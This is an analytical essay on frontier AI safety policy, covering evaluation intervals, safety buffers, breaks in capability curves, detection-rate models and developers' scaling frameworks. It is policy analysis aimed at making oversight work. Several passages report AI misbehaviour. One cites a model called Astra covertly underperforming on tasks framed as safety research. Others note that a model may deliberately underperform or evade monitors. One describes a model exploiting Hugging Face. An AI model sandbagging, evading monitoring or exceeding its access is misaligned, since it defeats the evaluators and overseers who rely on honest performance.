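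By November, Anthropic had said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the same policy and METR's public findings that Anthropic had probably already crossed it.

More data would not settle this disagreement soon, because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 contains the threshold. In the earlier example, five releases were enough to detect a doubling, but an observer would need 22 to distinguish a rate of 1.9 from a rate of 2. At one release every two months, that would take nearly four years. The words "observes or expects" let Anthropic act sooner on a forecast, but they also leave the timing to its judgement.

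The condition about causes is no easier to check. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It had no decisive evidence for this, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves, as EconoTimes reports. METR found that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Readers can't examine the case in full because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

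A developer whose index rises at a steady rate would also have trouble identifying the cause. AI may be contributing little to its research, or it may be making up for a slowdown elsewhere, a case that Anthropic's July revision left outside the threshold. AI's contribution may also have begun to grow only recently, in which case the change would show in the index only after several more models.

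## Evaluation intervals and safety buffers when the curve breaks

Earlier scores usually give little warning of a sharp break, and confirming a change of pace can take many releases. An evaluation-triggered commitment therefore has to protect people even when nobody knows where the next break is. A developer can shorten the evaluation interval, which is the maximum growth in effective compute (or the maximum time) allowed between two rounds of tests. It can also widen the safety buffer, which is the gap between the score that triggers the commitment and the score considered dangerous.

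The worst case is a model that scores just below the alarm. Training continues, and nobody checks again until the interval is over. By then the model has gained ability from the extra training, and someone may have found a better way to fine-tune it or given it better tools. The earlier test may also have understated what it could do. The rule works only if all of this together is smaller than the buffer:

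gain between evaluations + later gains from fine-tuning and tools + measurement error < safety buffer

When growth comes in factors, as on a log-log plot, the gains multiply:

kˢ · u · m < D/A

Here *k* is the growth in effective compute between evaluations and *s* is the slope of the capability curve. Fine-tuning and tools later raise the score by a factor *u*, and the model's true ability is *m* times what the test measured. The buffer is *D*/*A*, where *A* is the alarm level and *D* is the danger level. The developer chooses *k* and *A* and can reduce *m* by testing more thoroughly, but does not control *s*, which changes when the curve breaks.

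### A fourfold interval before and after a break

Suppose the success rate on a dangerous task doubles with every tenfold increase in effective compute, and the developer tests after every fourfold increase. On a logarithmic scale, a fourfold increase is 0.6 of a tenfold one, so the success rate grows by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5, between tests. If the alarm is set at half the danger level, a model just below it will reach about three quarters of the danger level by the next test. That leaves a margin of a factor of 1.3 for fine-tuning, tools and measurement error.

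If the curve breaks and success starts to grow thirtyfold with every tenfold increase in compute, it grows by a factor of 7.8 over the same interval. A model that scored just below the alarm level on one test would be at nearly four times the danger level by the next. If the break comes halfway through the interval, after compute has doubled, success still grows by a factor of 3.4 over the full interval.

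The table shows what other intervals would require. The fourth column keeps the factor of 1.3 in reserve, and the last column assumes effective compute grows twelvefold a year.

| Growth in compute between evaluations | Growth in success before the break | Growth in success after the break | Highest safe alarm after the break, as a share of the danger level | Evaluations a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
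| 1.33-fold | 1.1 | 1.5 | 50% | 8.7 |
| 1.6-fold | 1.2 | 2.0 | 38% | 5.3 |
| 2-fold | 1.2 | 2.8 | 27% | 3.6 |
| 4-fold | 1.5 | 7.8 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 | 14 | 5% | 1.4 |

To keep the alarm at half the danger level, the developer would have to test at about every 1.6-fold increase, which would use up the whole buffer. To keep the reserve as well, it would have to test at every 1.33-fold increase, or nearly nine times a year. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic wanted a full round of testing and the resulting decision to take about a month, so on this schedule its evaluators would be testing almost continuously.

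The alternative is to keep the fourfold interval and lower the alarm to a tenth of the danger level. On the old slope, a model at a tenth of the danger level needs about 2,100 times more compute to become dangerous, which is about three years of growth. If no break comes, the developer would have to add safeguards or halt about three years earlier than necessary.

Measurement error also reduces the reserve of 1.3. Suppose the danger level is a 20 percent success rate, the alarm is at 10 percent, and evaluators make 100 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 15 percent will still score below 10 percent about one time in 18. Measurement error alone can therefore take up a factor of 1.5, which exceeds the reserve, so the rule fails even before the break. With 1,000 attempts, the factor is about 1.16, which leaves roughly 13 percent for later improvements. Fine-tuning can add far more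 than that. In the SWE-bench experiment described earlier, it raised success up to nearly ninefold. If a developer tests a model without first fine-tuning it for the task, an attacker could use up the buffer by fine-tuning it.

### The first schedules

In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that specified both an evaluation interval and a safety buffer. The company promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, deliberately larger than the interval, so that training could continue safely while staff ran the tests. It counted a model as dangerous if post-training costing less than 1 percent of the training budget could bring out dangerous abilities.

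Anthropic acknowledged the risk of overshooting the danger level. Developers train models in discrete sizes, testing a model partway through training takes effort, and serious tests can be slow because they probably require fine-tuning. If a model passed the danger level during training, the company would lock down access to it, consider deleting it, and revise the policy, for instance by testing more often.

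OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed in December 2023. OpenAI promised to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. The framework gave no figure for a buffer. Instead, staff would forecast risks, and safeguards would apply once a model reached a risk level or OpenAI expected it to.

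Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, released in May 2024, aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It equated the sixfold increase with roughly a 2- to 2.5-fold increase in model size. The tests were meant to give a warning before a model came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress, of the danger level.

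| Schedule | Compute between evaluations | Time between evaluations | Stated buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4-fold | 3 months | 6-fold |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2-fold | As often as necessary | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6-fold | 3 months of fine-tuning | 6-fold, or 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to May 2025 | 4-fold | 6 months | No figure |

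Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both replaced these texts since. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* dates that company's version 3.1 to April 2026.

### The growth rates behind the numbers

None of these documents states how fast a dangerous ability would grow with compute. Anthropic's 2023 rule appears not to need this information, because its evaluation interval and safety buffer are both defined in terms of compute. The fourfold interval is smaller than the sixfold buffer however steep the curve is.

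The slope matters again when evaluators design the test. They can't observe how far a model is, in compute, from a danger that no model has reached, so they have to set the alarm at a test score. It should be the score of a model with a sixth of the compute of a dangerous one, and to find it they need the slope of the curve between the two models. On the example's gentle slope, a sixfold increase in compute multiplies success by 1.7, so they would put the alarm at 58 percent of the danger level. If the curve then breaks, getting from 58 percent to the danger level takes only 1.44 times as much compute, and the next test may not come until compute has grown fourfold.

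More generally, a compute buffer *B* with an interval *k* works only if the true slope is at most log *B*/log *k* times the slope the evaluators assumed. For Anthropic's figures this ratio is 1.29, so the curve could become 29 percent steeper before the rule failed, provided there were no other errors. For Google DeepMind's it is exactly 1, so any steepening would defeat the rule. As worded, Google DeepMind's buffer also covered either a sixfold increase in compute or three months of fine-tuning, but not both, although a model could gain nearly both between two tests. In the example the slope becomes 4.9 times steeper. To cover that, a developer would need a 900-fold buffer with tests at every fourfold increase, or a thirtyfold buffer with tests at every doubling.

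Google DeepMind includes a forecast in its definition of the alarm, which should go off when a critical level "may be reached before the evaluations are run again". This is the right condition, but a developer can apply it only if it can estimate how much capability the next sixfold increase might add, and a sharp break in the curve makes that very hard.

The extra room in Anthropic's buffer was meant to allow time for testing. Suppose a new model will use ten times the compute of the last one tested, and training runs at a constant pace for 100 days. The new model would reach four times the earlier model's compute on day 40 and six times on day 60. Evaluators would have 20 days to fine-tune the partly trained model, test it and reach a decision, less than the month that Anthropic later allowed.

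For most of the year, though, the time limit would have triggered evaluations before the fourfold compute rule did. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, it grows by a factor of 1.9 in three months and 3.5 in six. Anthropic's October 2024 change from a three-month to a six-month evaluation interval therefore mattered more than the fourfold rule, which stayed the same. After the break in the example, success would grow 2.5 times in three months but 6.3 times in six.

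Evaluation intervals set in months also become less protective as progress speeds up. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research was a model that could triple the pace of algorithmic progress. If algorithms normally improve effective compute 2.8-fold a year, tripling the pace would raise that to about 22-fold, and growing budgets would bring the total to about 90-fold. Effective compute would then grow threefold in three months and more than ninefold in six. An interval defined by effective compute adjusts automatically, as long as the developer measures effective compute well.

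How the developer measures effective compute affects whether a break triggers a test. In 2023 Anthropic suggested using loss on a test set, which hardly responds to a sudden gain in one skill. The 2024 policy defined effective compute by performance on relevant tasks, and Anthropic planned to track it on data about subjects such as coding and science. If performance means task scores, a 7.8-fold rise in success, read against the old slope, would look like a 900-fold increase in effective compute and immediately trigger a full evaluation. Frequent automatic tests that use few resources could then catch the break early in the interval. If performance means loss on text about coding, the measure would probably be nearly as smooth as the one suggested in 2023.

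### From a fixed buffer to a judgement

Anthropic's 2023 policy also covered evaluations that triggered too early. If one turned out to leave a buffer of more than sixfold, Anthropic would write new evaluations before continuing. This is reasonable while capabilities rise gradually, since an overcautious test stops useful work unnecessarily. But a developer can judge the size of the buffer only by the slope it has seen so far. A trigger that seems far too early on that slope may be just early enough if the curve steepens, and the developer could move it closer to the danger level shortly before that happens.

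In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure. Staff would instead have to show that a model was far enough below each threshold, and make informal forecasts of how much it would improve before the next full test. If they couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. If a model was only just below, the official responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase. Anthropic kept this schedule in the March and May 2025 versions of the policy.

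Requiring staff to show that a model is safe is an improvement, because doubt then leads to stronger safeguards. Allowing a shorter interval between evaluations near a threshold is also sensible, but it helps only if the model comes near the threshold before crossing it. In the example, a model at 30 percent of the danger level would look comfortably safe, but after the break, a fourfold increase in effective compute would take it to more than twice that level. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not yet rely on its forecasts to judge risk, and that it was very difficult to estimate later gains from fine-tuning.

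OpenAI's doubling rule set the shortest of the compute intervals, but after the break in the example, success still grows 2.8 times per doubling, so a model could go from below an alarm set at half the danger level to past the danger level between evaluations. OpenAI's reliance on forecasts has the same weakness as Anthropic's. In OpenAI's example, a newly discovered prompting technique leads staff to project a Critical model within six months, which would give the company time to act. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi saw big advantages in learning from deployed models, as OpenAI proposed, but thought the biggest danger was failing to anticipate what was coming in exactly the cases where something discontinuous happened.

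### How often tests miss a crossing

So far measurement error has been a fixed factor. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, treat it as a matter of probability. Their mathematical model of a testing programme makes four main assumptions:

- Every danger has a place on a single scale of severity, *y*, and each test probes one level of it.
- Tests at level *y* have a sensitivity *r*(*y*), the rate at which they detect an ability that the AI system really has.
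- An AI system fails every test above its true level, so there are no false alarms.
- The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any test has detected the ability.

If the true level is *y*ₜ and the threshold is *y**, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from *y** to *y*ₜ

With a constant sensitivity *r*, the chance of a miss is e^(−r·(yₜ − y*)), which shrinks exponentially as the system moves further past the threshold. On average, the estimate is about 1/*r* too low.

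Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. They compare a weak testing programme with one four times as sensitive. Sensitivities of 0.5 and 2 per unit reproduce their results. The lags below are in units of danger and include only the threshold crossings that the tests eventually detect.

| Where the tests are sensitive | Weak programme | Strong programme |
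|---|---|---|
| Equally at all levels | Misses just under 10%, with a lag of 1.5 | Misses almost none, with a lag of 0.5 |
| Hardly at all above level 6 | Misses 40%, with a lag of 1.27 | Misses about 10%, with a lag just under 0.5 |
| Hardly at all above level 6, with the threshold set above that | Misses more than 80%, with a lag of about 1 | Misses more than 80%, with a lag of about 1 |

The weak programme's average lag falls from 1.5 to 1.27 when its tests get worse, because the crossings it would have detected late now go undetected. A short average lag in past detections is therefore poor evidence that a testing programme works.

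Bova and colleagues also assume that a test gives the same result each time until someone changes it, so running the same tests twice as often does not help detect an ability they miss. Shorter intervals reduce how far a system can advance between tests, while better tests miss less, and neither can replace the other. The formula implies that the buffer must be at least the gain in one interval plus 3/*r* for a 95 percent chance that the alarm has gone off by the last test before danger. The 3/*r* term adds 1.5 units for the strong programme and 6 units, more than half of the scale, for the weak one.

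In this model, a break that takes a system far past the threshold is easier to detect at the next test than a small jump. If the weak programme is equally sensitive at all levels, it misses a system one unit past the threshold 61 percent of the time, but a system five units past it only 8 percent of the time. By the time of that test, however, the developer already has a very dangerous system. The jump may also reach a level that few tests cover. If the programme's sensitivity drops above level 6, its miss rate for the system five units past the threshold rises from 8 to 41 percent.

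Bova and colleagues found that concentrating tests near the abilities of current systems, as evaluators with a limited budget might well do, makes estimates of danger fall further and further behind. They warn that people who rely too heavily on past trends may predict inflection points in danger much too late, even if their estimates have been accurate so far. Evaluators who put every test at the threshold, however, see no trend on the way there and may be reassured by the lack of warning signs. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting the budget between tests near the frontier and tests of much more severe abilities.

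They also simulated a market in which competition drives down spending on new tests. The early tests keep the estimate accurate for a while, but the error rises suddenly once AI systems outgrow them. A long record of accurate estimates could therefore come just before a large failure.

All the numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues considered applying the model to real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, but found it hard to work out how sensitive those tests were. Real tests also produce false alarms, real dangers can't all be measured on one scale, and an AI system may deliberately underperform. So a developer can use the model to understand why a buffer has to cover both the interval between tests and the dangers the tests miss, but not to work out how large the buffer should be.

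### The case that large jumps are rare

All of this would matter little if steep breaks hardly ever happened. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind have made the strongest case that they are rare. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* bases its safety plans on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, data and research effort. The paper allows for some unpredictable improvements, and argues that a developer can cope with sudden ones as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. An improvement is too large if a model goes from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single jump.

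Shah and colleagues start with the history of other technologies. When thousands of people work on a problem, they divide it into many parts. If the parts depend on each other, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks, and if they can substitute for each other, total progress is a sum of many contributions whose ups and downs partly cancel. To check whether sudden leaps are rare, Shah and colleagues cite Grace and colleagues, who searched for them in measures that people were trying to improve. They found several leaps that equalled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. But they had looked hard for such cases, and Grace concluded that the chance of a similar leap in AI was fairly low.

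Shah and colleagues also argue that broad measures of AI ability have grown smoothly. They cite one study in which the average error on 17 tasks was predictable to within 1 percentage point from models that used a twentieth of the compute. Another study predicted scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU across a tenfold increase in compute, with errors of up to 20 points. They also cite the pooled data of Ruan and colleagues.

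Individual tasks do show jumps, but Shah and colleagues found that most reported jumps were no larger than 50 percentage points. In the literature, they found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90 percent. GPT-3 did so on MAWPS, a set of mathematical word problems, with more than a tenfold increase in training compute. GPT-4 did so on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a competition to find problems that larger models do worse on, with about a tenfold increase. New models rarely use that much more compute than their predecessors. Shah and colleagues therefore conclude that very large jumps are rare, especially when evaluators measure at fairly close increments of compute.

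This supports testing at short intervals. If an ability takes a tenfold increase in compute to go from chance to 90 percent, a developer that tests at every fourfold increase will see at least one score in between, and one that tests at every doubling will see at least three. In those two cases, however, there was no model in between, so the whole rise might have happened within a 1.5-fold increase.

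Shah and colleagues also raise several objections to their own case. A metric that shows smoother progress may be obvious only in hindsight. Most studies of emergence keep prompts and tools fixed while models grow, so studies that also improved those could reveal larger jumps. An outsider might discover a technique that greatly improves models already in public use, giving users abilities that no one had tested for safety. They accept that less predictable progress requires wider safety margins, and that beyond some point adequate protection becomes impractical.

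### Rare jumps and particular dangers

A safety buffer protects against one ability at a time, and Shah and colleagues note that performance on single tasks is often unpredictable even when the overall score is predictable. A forecast error of 20 points may be acceptable for a broad benchmark, but for a dangerous task with a predicted success rate of 10 percent, the developer could not tell whether the true rate was zero or 30 percent.

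Shah and colleagues also use a much higher standard for a worrying jump than a safety buffer needs. After the break in the example, a model could go from 5 percent success to 39 percent within one fourfold interval. This 34-point jump is well within the range they treat as ordinary for reported emergence, but it would take the model from half the danger level to almost four times that level. They discount moderate jumps because the dangers they worry about most involve complex plans, which require reliable performance. That reasoning does not apply to an attacker who needs only one success in many attempts.

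A jump in one narrow skill does little harm while a model still lacks other skills an attack requires, but it matters a great deal when that skill is the last one missing. Suppose an attack has four necessary parts, and a model succeeds at three of them 90 percent of the time but at the fourth only 1 percent of the time. Its overall success rate is 0.7 percent. If it suddenly learns to do the fourth part 90 percent of the time, the overall rate rises to 66 percent. As models become generally capable, the number of dangerous tasks for which they lack only one skill is likely to grow.

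Jumps that are rare for any one ability in any one interval can still be likely across many abilities and intervals. If a jump big enough to defeat the buffer has a 2 percent probability for each dangerous ability in each interval, a developer that watches ten abilities over five intervals faces 50 chances of one. If those chances are independent, the probability of at least one jump is 64 percent. Nobody knows the true probability of such a jump, and the benchmark record is a weak guide to it because researchers did not choose benchmarks to resemble dangerous tasks.

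The jump in hacking ability from Sol to Astra does not refute approximate continuity, because nobody outside OpenAI can plot it against compute, and Shah and colleagues make no claim about the pace of progress over time. They expect that AI could speed up research so much that abilities jump in a short time, and they would still call this continuous because research effort would have jumped too. But evaluations are scheduled by months elapsed and estimated effective compute, not by research effort. A surge of automated research could therefore take a model through the whole safety buffer between two tests without a break in the curve as Shah and colleagues define it.

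## Safeguards that do not wait for a confirmed crossing

A developer that can't tell how fast an ability will grow can still make its safeguards depend less on that prediction. It can add safeguards while the danger is still uncertain, argue that a model would be safe even with the dangerous ability, or base its obligations on training compute, which it knows in advance. It can also publish forecasts for others to check and scale up its models in smaller steps. Each measure has drawbacks and can still fail if the break is severe enough.

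### Acting on doubt

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. Anthropic had not established that the model had reached the capability threshold for ASL-3, which concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But its policy also required ASL-3 for models that it could not yet show to be far enough below the threshold.

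The safeguards were ready because Anthropic had started work on them one model earlier. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3, but the company saw a growing risk that one of its next models would. ASL-3 includes filters that read requests and answers and block a narrow class of weapons-related content. It also includes more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights (its parameters), including a limit on how fast data can leave the secure systems. The weights are so large that a thief would have to copy them slowly or cause a suspicious burst of traffic. The filters add a moderate amount of computation to normal use and sometimes block legitimate questions.

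A developer that acts when it cannot rule out danger can act much earlier than one that waits for proof of danger. Suppose the danger level is a 20 percent success rate and evaluators make 100 attempts. They need at least 28 successes to show with 95 percent confidence that the model is above that level, and 13 or fewer to show that it is below. A developer that waits for proof of danger acts at 28 successes, while one that requires proof of safety acts at 14. If the success rate doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and compute grows twelvefold a year, acting at half the score gains about 11 months. If the curve has broken and the success rate grows thirtyfold with every tenfold increase in compute, it gains about ten weeks.

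If an unforeseen break makes a model more dangerous than its tests showed, safeguards already in place still work, provided the danger is of the kind they were built for. Anthropic designed ASL-3 to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, and the filters covered only the weapons listed above. They did not cover hacking, where Mythos Preview's capabilities jumped a year later. Anthropic no longer relied on one evaluation, but it still needed another to rule out that Opus 4 required the next level of protection.

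OpenAI's work on Astra shows how much precaution can disrupt development when the safeguards are not ready. The company began to restrict work on Astra on 7 August 2026, 25 days before it concluded that the model was Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Many other jobs involving Astra stayed on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems.

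Doubts about Astra were only part of the reason. A different OpenAI model had exploited Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. After retrospective tests, OpenAI believed that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). That suggests the company had suitable safeguards but had not applied them everywhere. Its monitoring focused on the internal work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools.

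OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the monitored work.

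This trigger only requires OpenAI to judge whether a model is at least as capable as Sol, without estimating how far it is from danger. A sudden jump in capability would therefore still set off the trigger, although a much stronger model might be able to evade the monitors.

Precaution also has drawbacks for users. Axios reported that OpenAI acknowledged restricting Astra's hacking abilities would block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own security flaws. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, with stronger protections against harmful hacking.

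### The zone of ambiguity

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections, it planned to keep testing Opus 4 and said it might remove or adjust them if the model turned out to be below the threshold. Nine months later, Anthropic reported that biological risk was still in the "zone of ambiguity" between low and high, even though it had supported an extensive laboratory trial.

Repeating the same tests would reduce sampling error, but it would not resolve the main doubt, which is whether a model that succeeds on them could help someone make a weapon. Hacking ability is easier to evaluate because evaluators can let a model attack real software in isolation and see whether it succeeds, but nobody can run the equivalent test for a biological weapon.

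The delay in getting a study's result matters as much as the uncertainty about it. At twelvefold annual growth, effective compute grows 6.4-fold in nine months, which is more than the buffer in Anthropic's 2023 policy. If a nine-month study finds that the model it tested was dangerous, newer models probably are too. But if it finds that the model was safe, that is little evidence that newer ones are, especially if the capability curve has broken in the meantime.

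Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that its uncertainty about whether a threshold had been crossed weakened its public case. A company can protect its own models as a precaution without resolving that uncertainty, but it then has little evidence to convince anyone else.

### Arguments in place of fixed tests

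Anthropic had already moved away from fixed tests in October 2024, when it began to require a case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. It explained in the change log of its Responsible Scaling Policy that predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. Testing every three months had also left staff too little time to improve the tests. Anthropic wrote of the sixfold buffer that the science of evaluation was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer" needed.

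Version 3.0, from February 2026, goes further by recommending that, for each threshold, developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. It does not specify which tests or safeguards the argument must rely on.

In such an argument, a developer can claim either that a model is unable to cause the harm or that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could cause it. The first claim depends on the capability curve, and a break can suddenly make it false. It also depends on the model performing as well as it can. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research, against about 16 percent on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. The second claim can remain true after a break as long as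 the safeguards work against the stronger model.

Anthropic accepts that an early safety case about sabotage by AI systems may rely heavily on what models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it expects the case to draw on restrictions, monitoring and evidence about how models tend to behave. A developer is much better placed if it makes this change before a break in the capability curve than after.

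The main drawback is a loss of clarity. An outsider can check whether a model scored above 20 percent, but Anthropic warns that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment. It therefore thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make that decision, subject to some checks that later versions of the policy have changed.

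| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February | Strong arguments, regular Risk Reports, no unilateral commitment to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April | Notes that Anthropic may pause even when no commitment requires it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the company's oversight trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
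| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the threshold for automated research; lets a report describe the company as it stood up to 30 days earlier |

Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that sets out the dangers of its models, the safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. It must also publish a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model in internal use, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. A break that nobody has noticed therefore does not start the 30-day period.

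An argument also doesn't have to cover an ability that the policy leaves out. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the February rewrite removed the policy's references to hacking, which earlier versions had kept under assessment without a formal threshold. Mythos Preview's leap in hacking came two months later. Anthropic tested for the ability anyway, but its policy had no threshold for it, and version 3.4 still has none.

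### The end of the unilateral pause

Anthropic's earlier policy implied that the company would stop training or releasing models if it could not keep their risks acceptably low. Version 3.0 dropped this commitment. Existing safeguards stayed in place, but stronger ones, such as security against theft by states, became recommendations for the whole industry.

One reason Anthropic gave was that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also said that governments had been slow to act, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the protections its higher levels seemed to require. RAND, a research organisation, had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels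 to be easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the policy's intent.

According to Williams and Freund's summary of the company's argument, staff also had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so would have led to very costly safeguards or even a halt. This incentive matters most in the zone of ambiguity, where the evidence could support either decision.

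Williams and Freund were still worried. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and a report that admits high risk while defending a release will cause less alarm. They think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They note that some people feel misled because Anthropic had let them believe the commitment was binding. Outside review is required only in narrow circumstances, so the company will mostly be "grading its own homework". They also argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should press harder for regulation.

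Williams and Freund's overall view became more favourable on closer study. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy contained an escape clause. In 2023 the clause applied only in an extreme emergency, but from 2024 it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep, and they valued the new reports, especially their coverage of internal models.

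For an unforeseen break, though, the loss is greater than this balance suggests. If a model suddenly turns out to be far beyond existing safeguards, stopping may be the only adequate response. The old policy made stopping the default, though its enforcement was doubtful, while the new one leaves the decision mostly to Anthropic's discretion.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases. The first is if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that catastrophic risk is contained. "Highly capable" means that the model has crossed the threshold for automated research, so both commitments depend on recognising either full automation or a doubled rate of progress. The first also requires Anthropic to forecast competitors' capability curves,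 for which it has even less data than for its own.

### Triggers based on training compute

Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how much compute it will use. A rule based on that number needs no evaluation, so a poor metric or a model that hides its ability can't distort it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of serious large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about 30 times the compute used to train GPT-3. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. It places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

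Training compute is a poor guide to danger. Two models trained with equal compute can differ greatly in hacking ability if only one has trained on programming tasks. A fixed compute limit also becomes less protective as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a developer can match a 10²⁶-FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP after about 27 months. A limit lowered to keep up would cover many more harmless models.

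Because the trigger depends on compute alone, it still works when an unforeseen break occurs above the limit, but it does not cover a break below it. If every model above the limit had to have strong safeguards, those safeguards would be in place before the break. But the European and Californian rules mainly impose duties to assess, manage and report on risks. The compute limit then determines who must run evaluations, and protection still depends on those evaluations finding the danger in time.

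### A duty to forecast

Another approach is to require developers to predict when they will reach a threshold. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are well behind the most advanced ones. At first, the developer runs only inexpensive benchmarks, with alarm scores set below those of leading models from early 2024. It must also fit scaling laws to forecast how much training compute its models would need to exceed those scores, and share the estimates with an outside auditor every three to six months.

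Once a model passes an alarm score, stricter rules apply:

- The developer evaluates dangerous abilities at every fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months.
- Before training a larger model, it writes a safety case, a structured argument that the next increase will not cross a dangerous threshold without the necessary safeguards.
- A third party must approve the safety case, and the developer may not scale further than it allows.
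- If the developer can't confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security matches the model's capabilities, it halts frontier development until it can.

Forecasting works better for developers behind the frontier than for the leaders. When a follower predicts what its next model will do, it can look at the scores of stronger models that other developers have already built. If an ability jumped in those models, the follower can expect a jump too. METR applies this idea by letting a developer argue that its model lacks an ability because a comparable model has already been tested. A developer at the frontier has no stronger models to compare with, and METR cautions that even the template's stricter rules may not be adequate for the most advanced companies.

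An approved forecast can go badly wrong at a break. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 5 percent of the time, the danger level is 20 percent, and success has been doubling with every tenfold increase in compute. Based on that trend, the developer would expect to be able to increase compute almost a hundredfold safely. But if success starts to grow thirtyfold with every tenfold increase, the model reaches 20 percent after only a 2.6-fold increase. The requirement to evaluate at every fourfold increase would limit the overshoot but not prevent it.

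The duty is still worth having because it puts the developer's assumptions on record. An auditor can compare past forecasts with results and object if a safety case assumes, without evidence, that a curve will stay straight. The cost of some small training runs, staff time and the auditor's fees is modest compared with that of a halt. But people may treat an approved forecast as permission to stop looking for breaks in the curve.

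### Smaller steps

A developer can also limit how much stronger each new model is than the last one it tested. Unlike testing more often, this means the developer does not create the larger model until it has understood the smaller one. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and evaluated models on a smaller scale to check their behaviour and its safeguards.

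Training the extra models takes additional compute. If each model uses *k* times the compute of the one before, all the earlier models together use about 1/(*k* − 1) as much as the final one. That is a third as much for fourfold steps, an equal amount for doublings, and three times as much for steps of 1.33. A developer can avoid most of this extra compute by pausing a single long run for testing at each step, but the run then takes longer. If each round of testing takes a month, increasing compute a hundredfold by doublings means about seven months of waiting, compared with about four for fourfold steps.

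Smaller steps reduce the overshoot from any break that is steep but continuous. They help much less if identical runs can differ in whether they gain an ability, as in the addition experiments of Zhao and colleagues, because the whole jump can then happen in one small step. Steps defined by compute also miss jumps caused by new training data or better tools.

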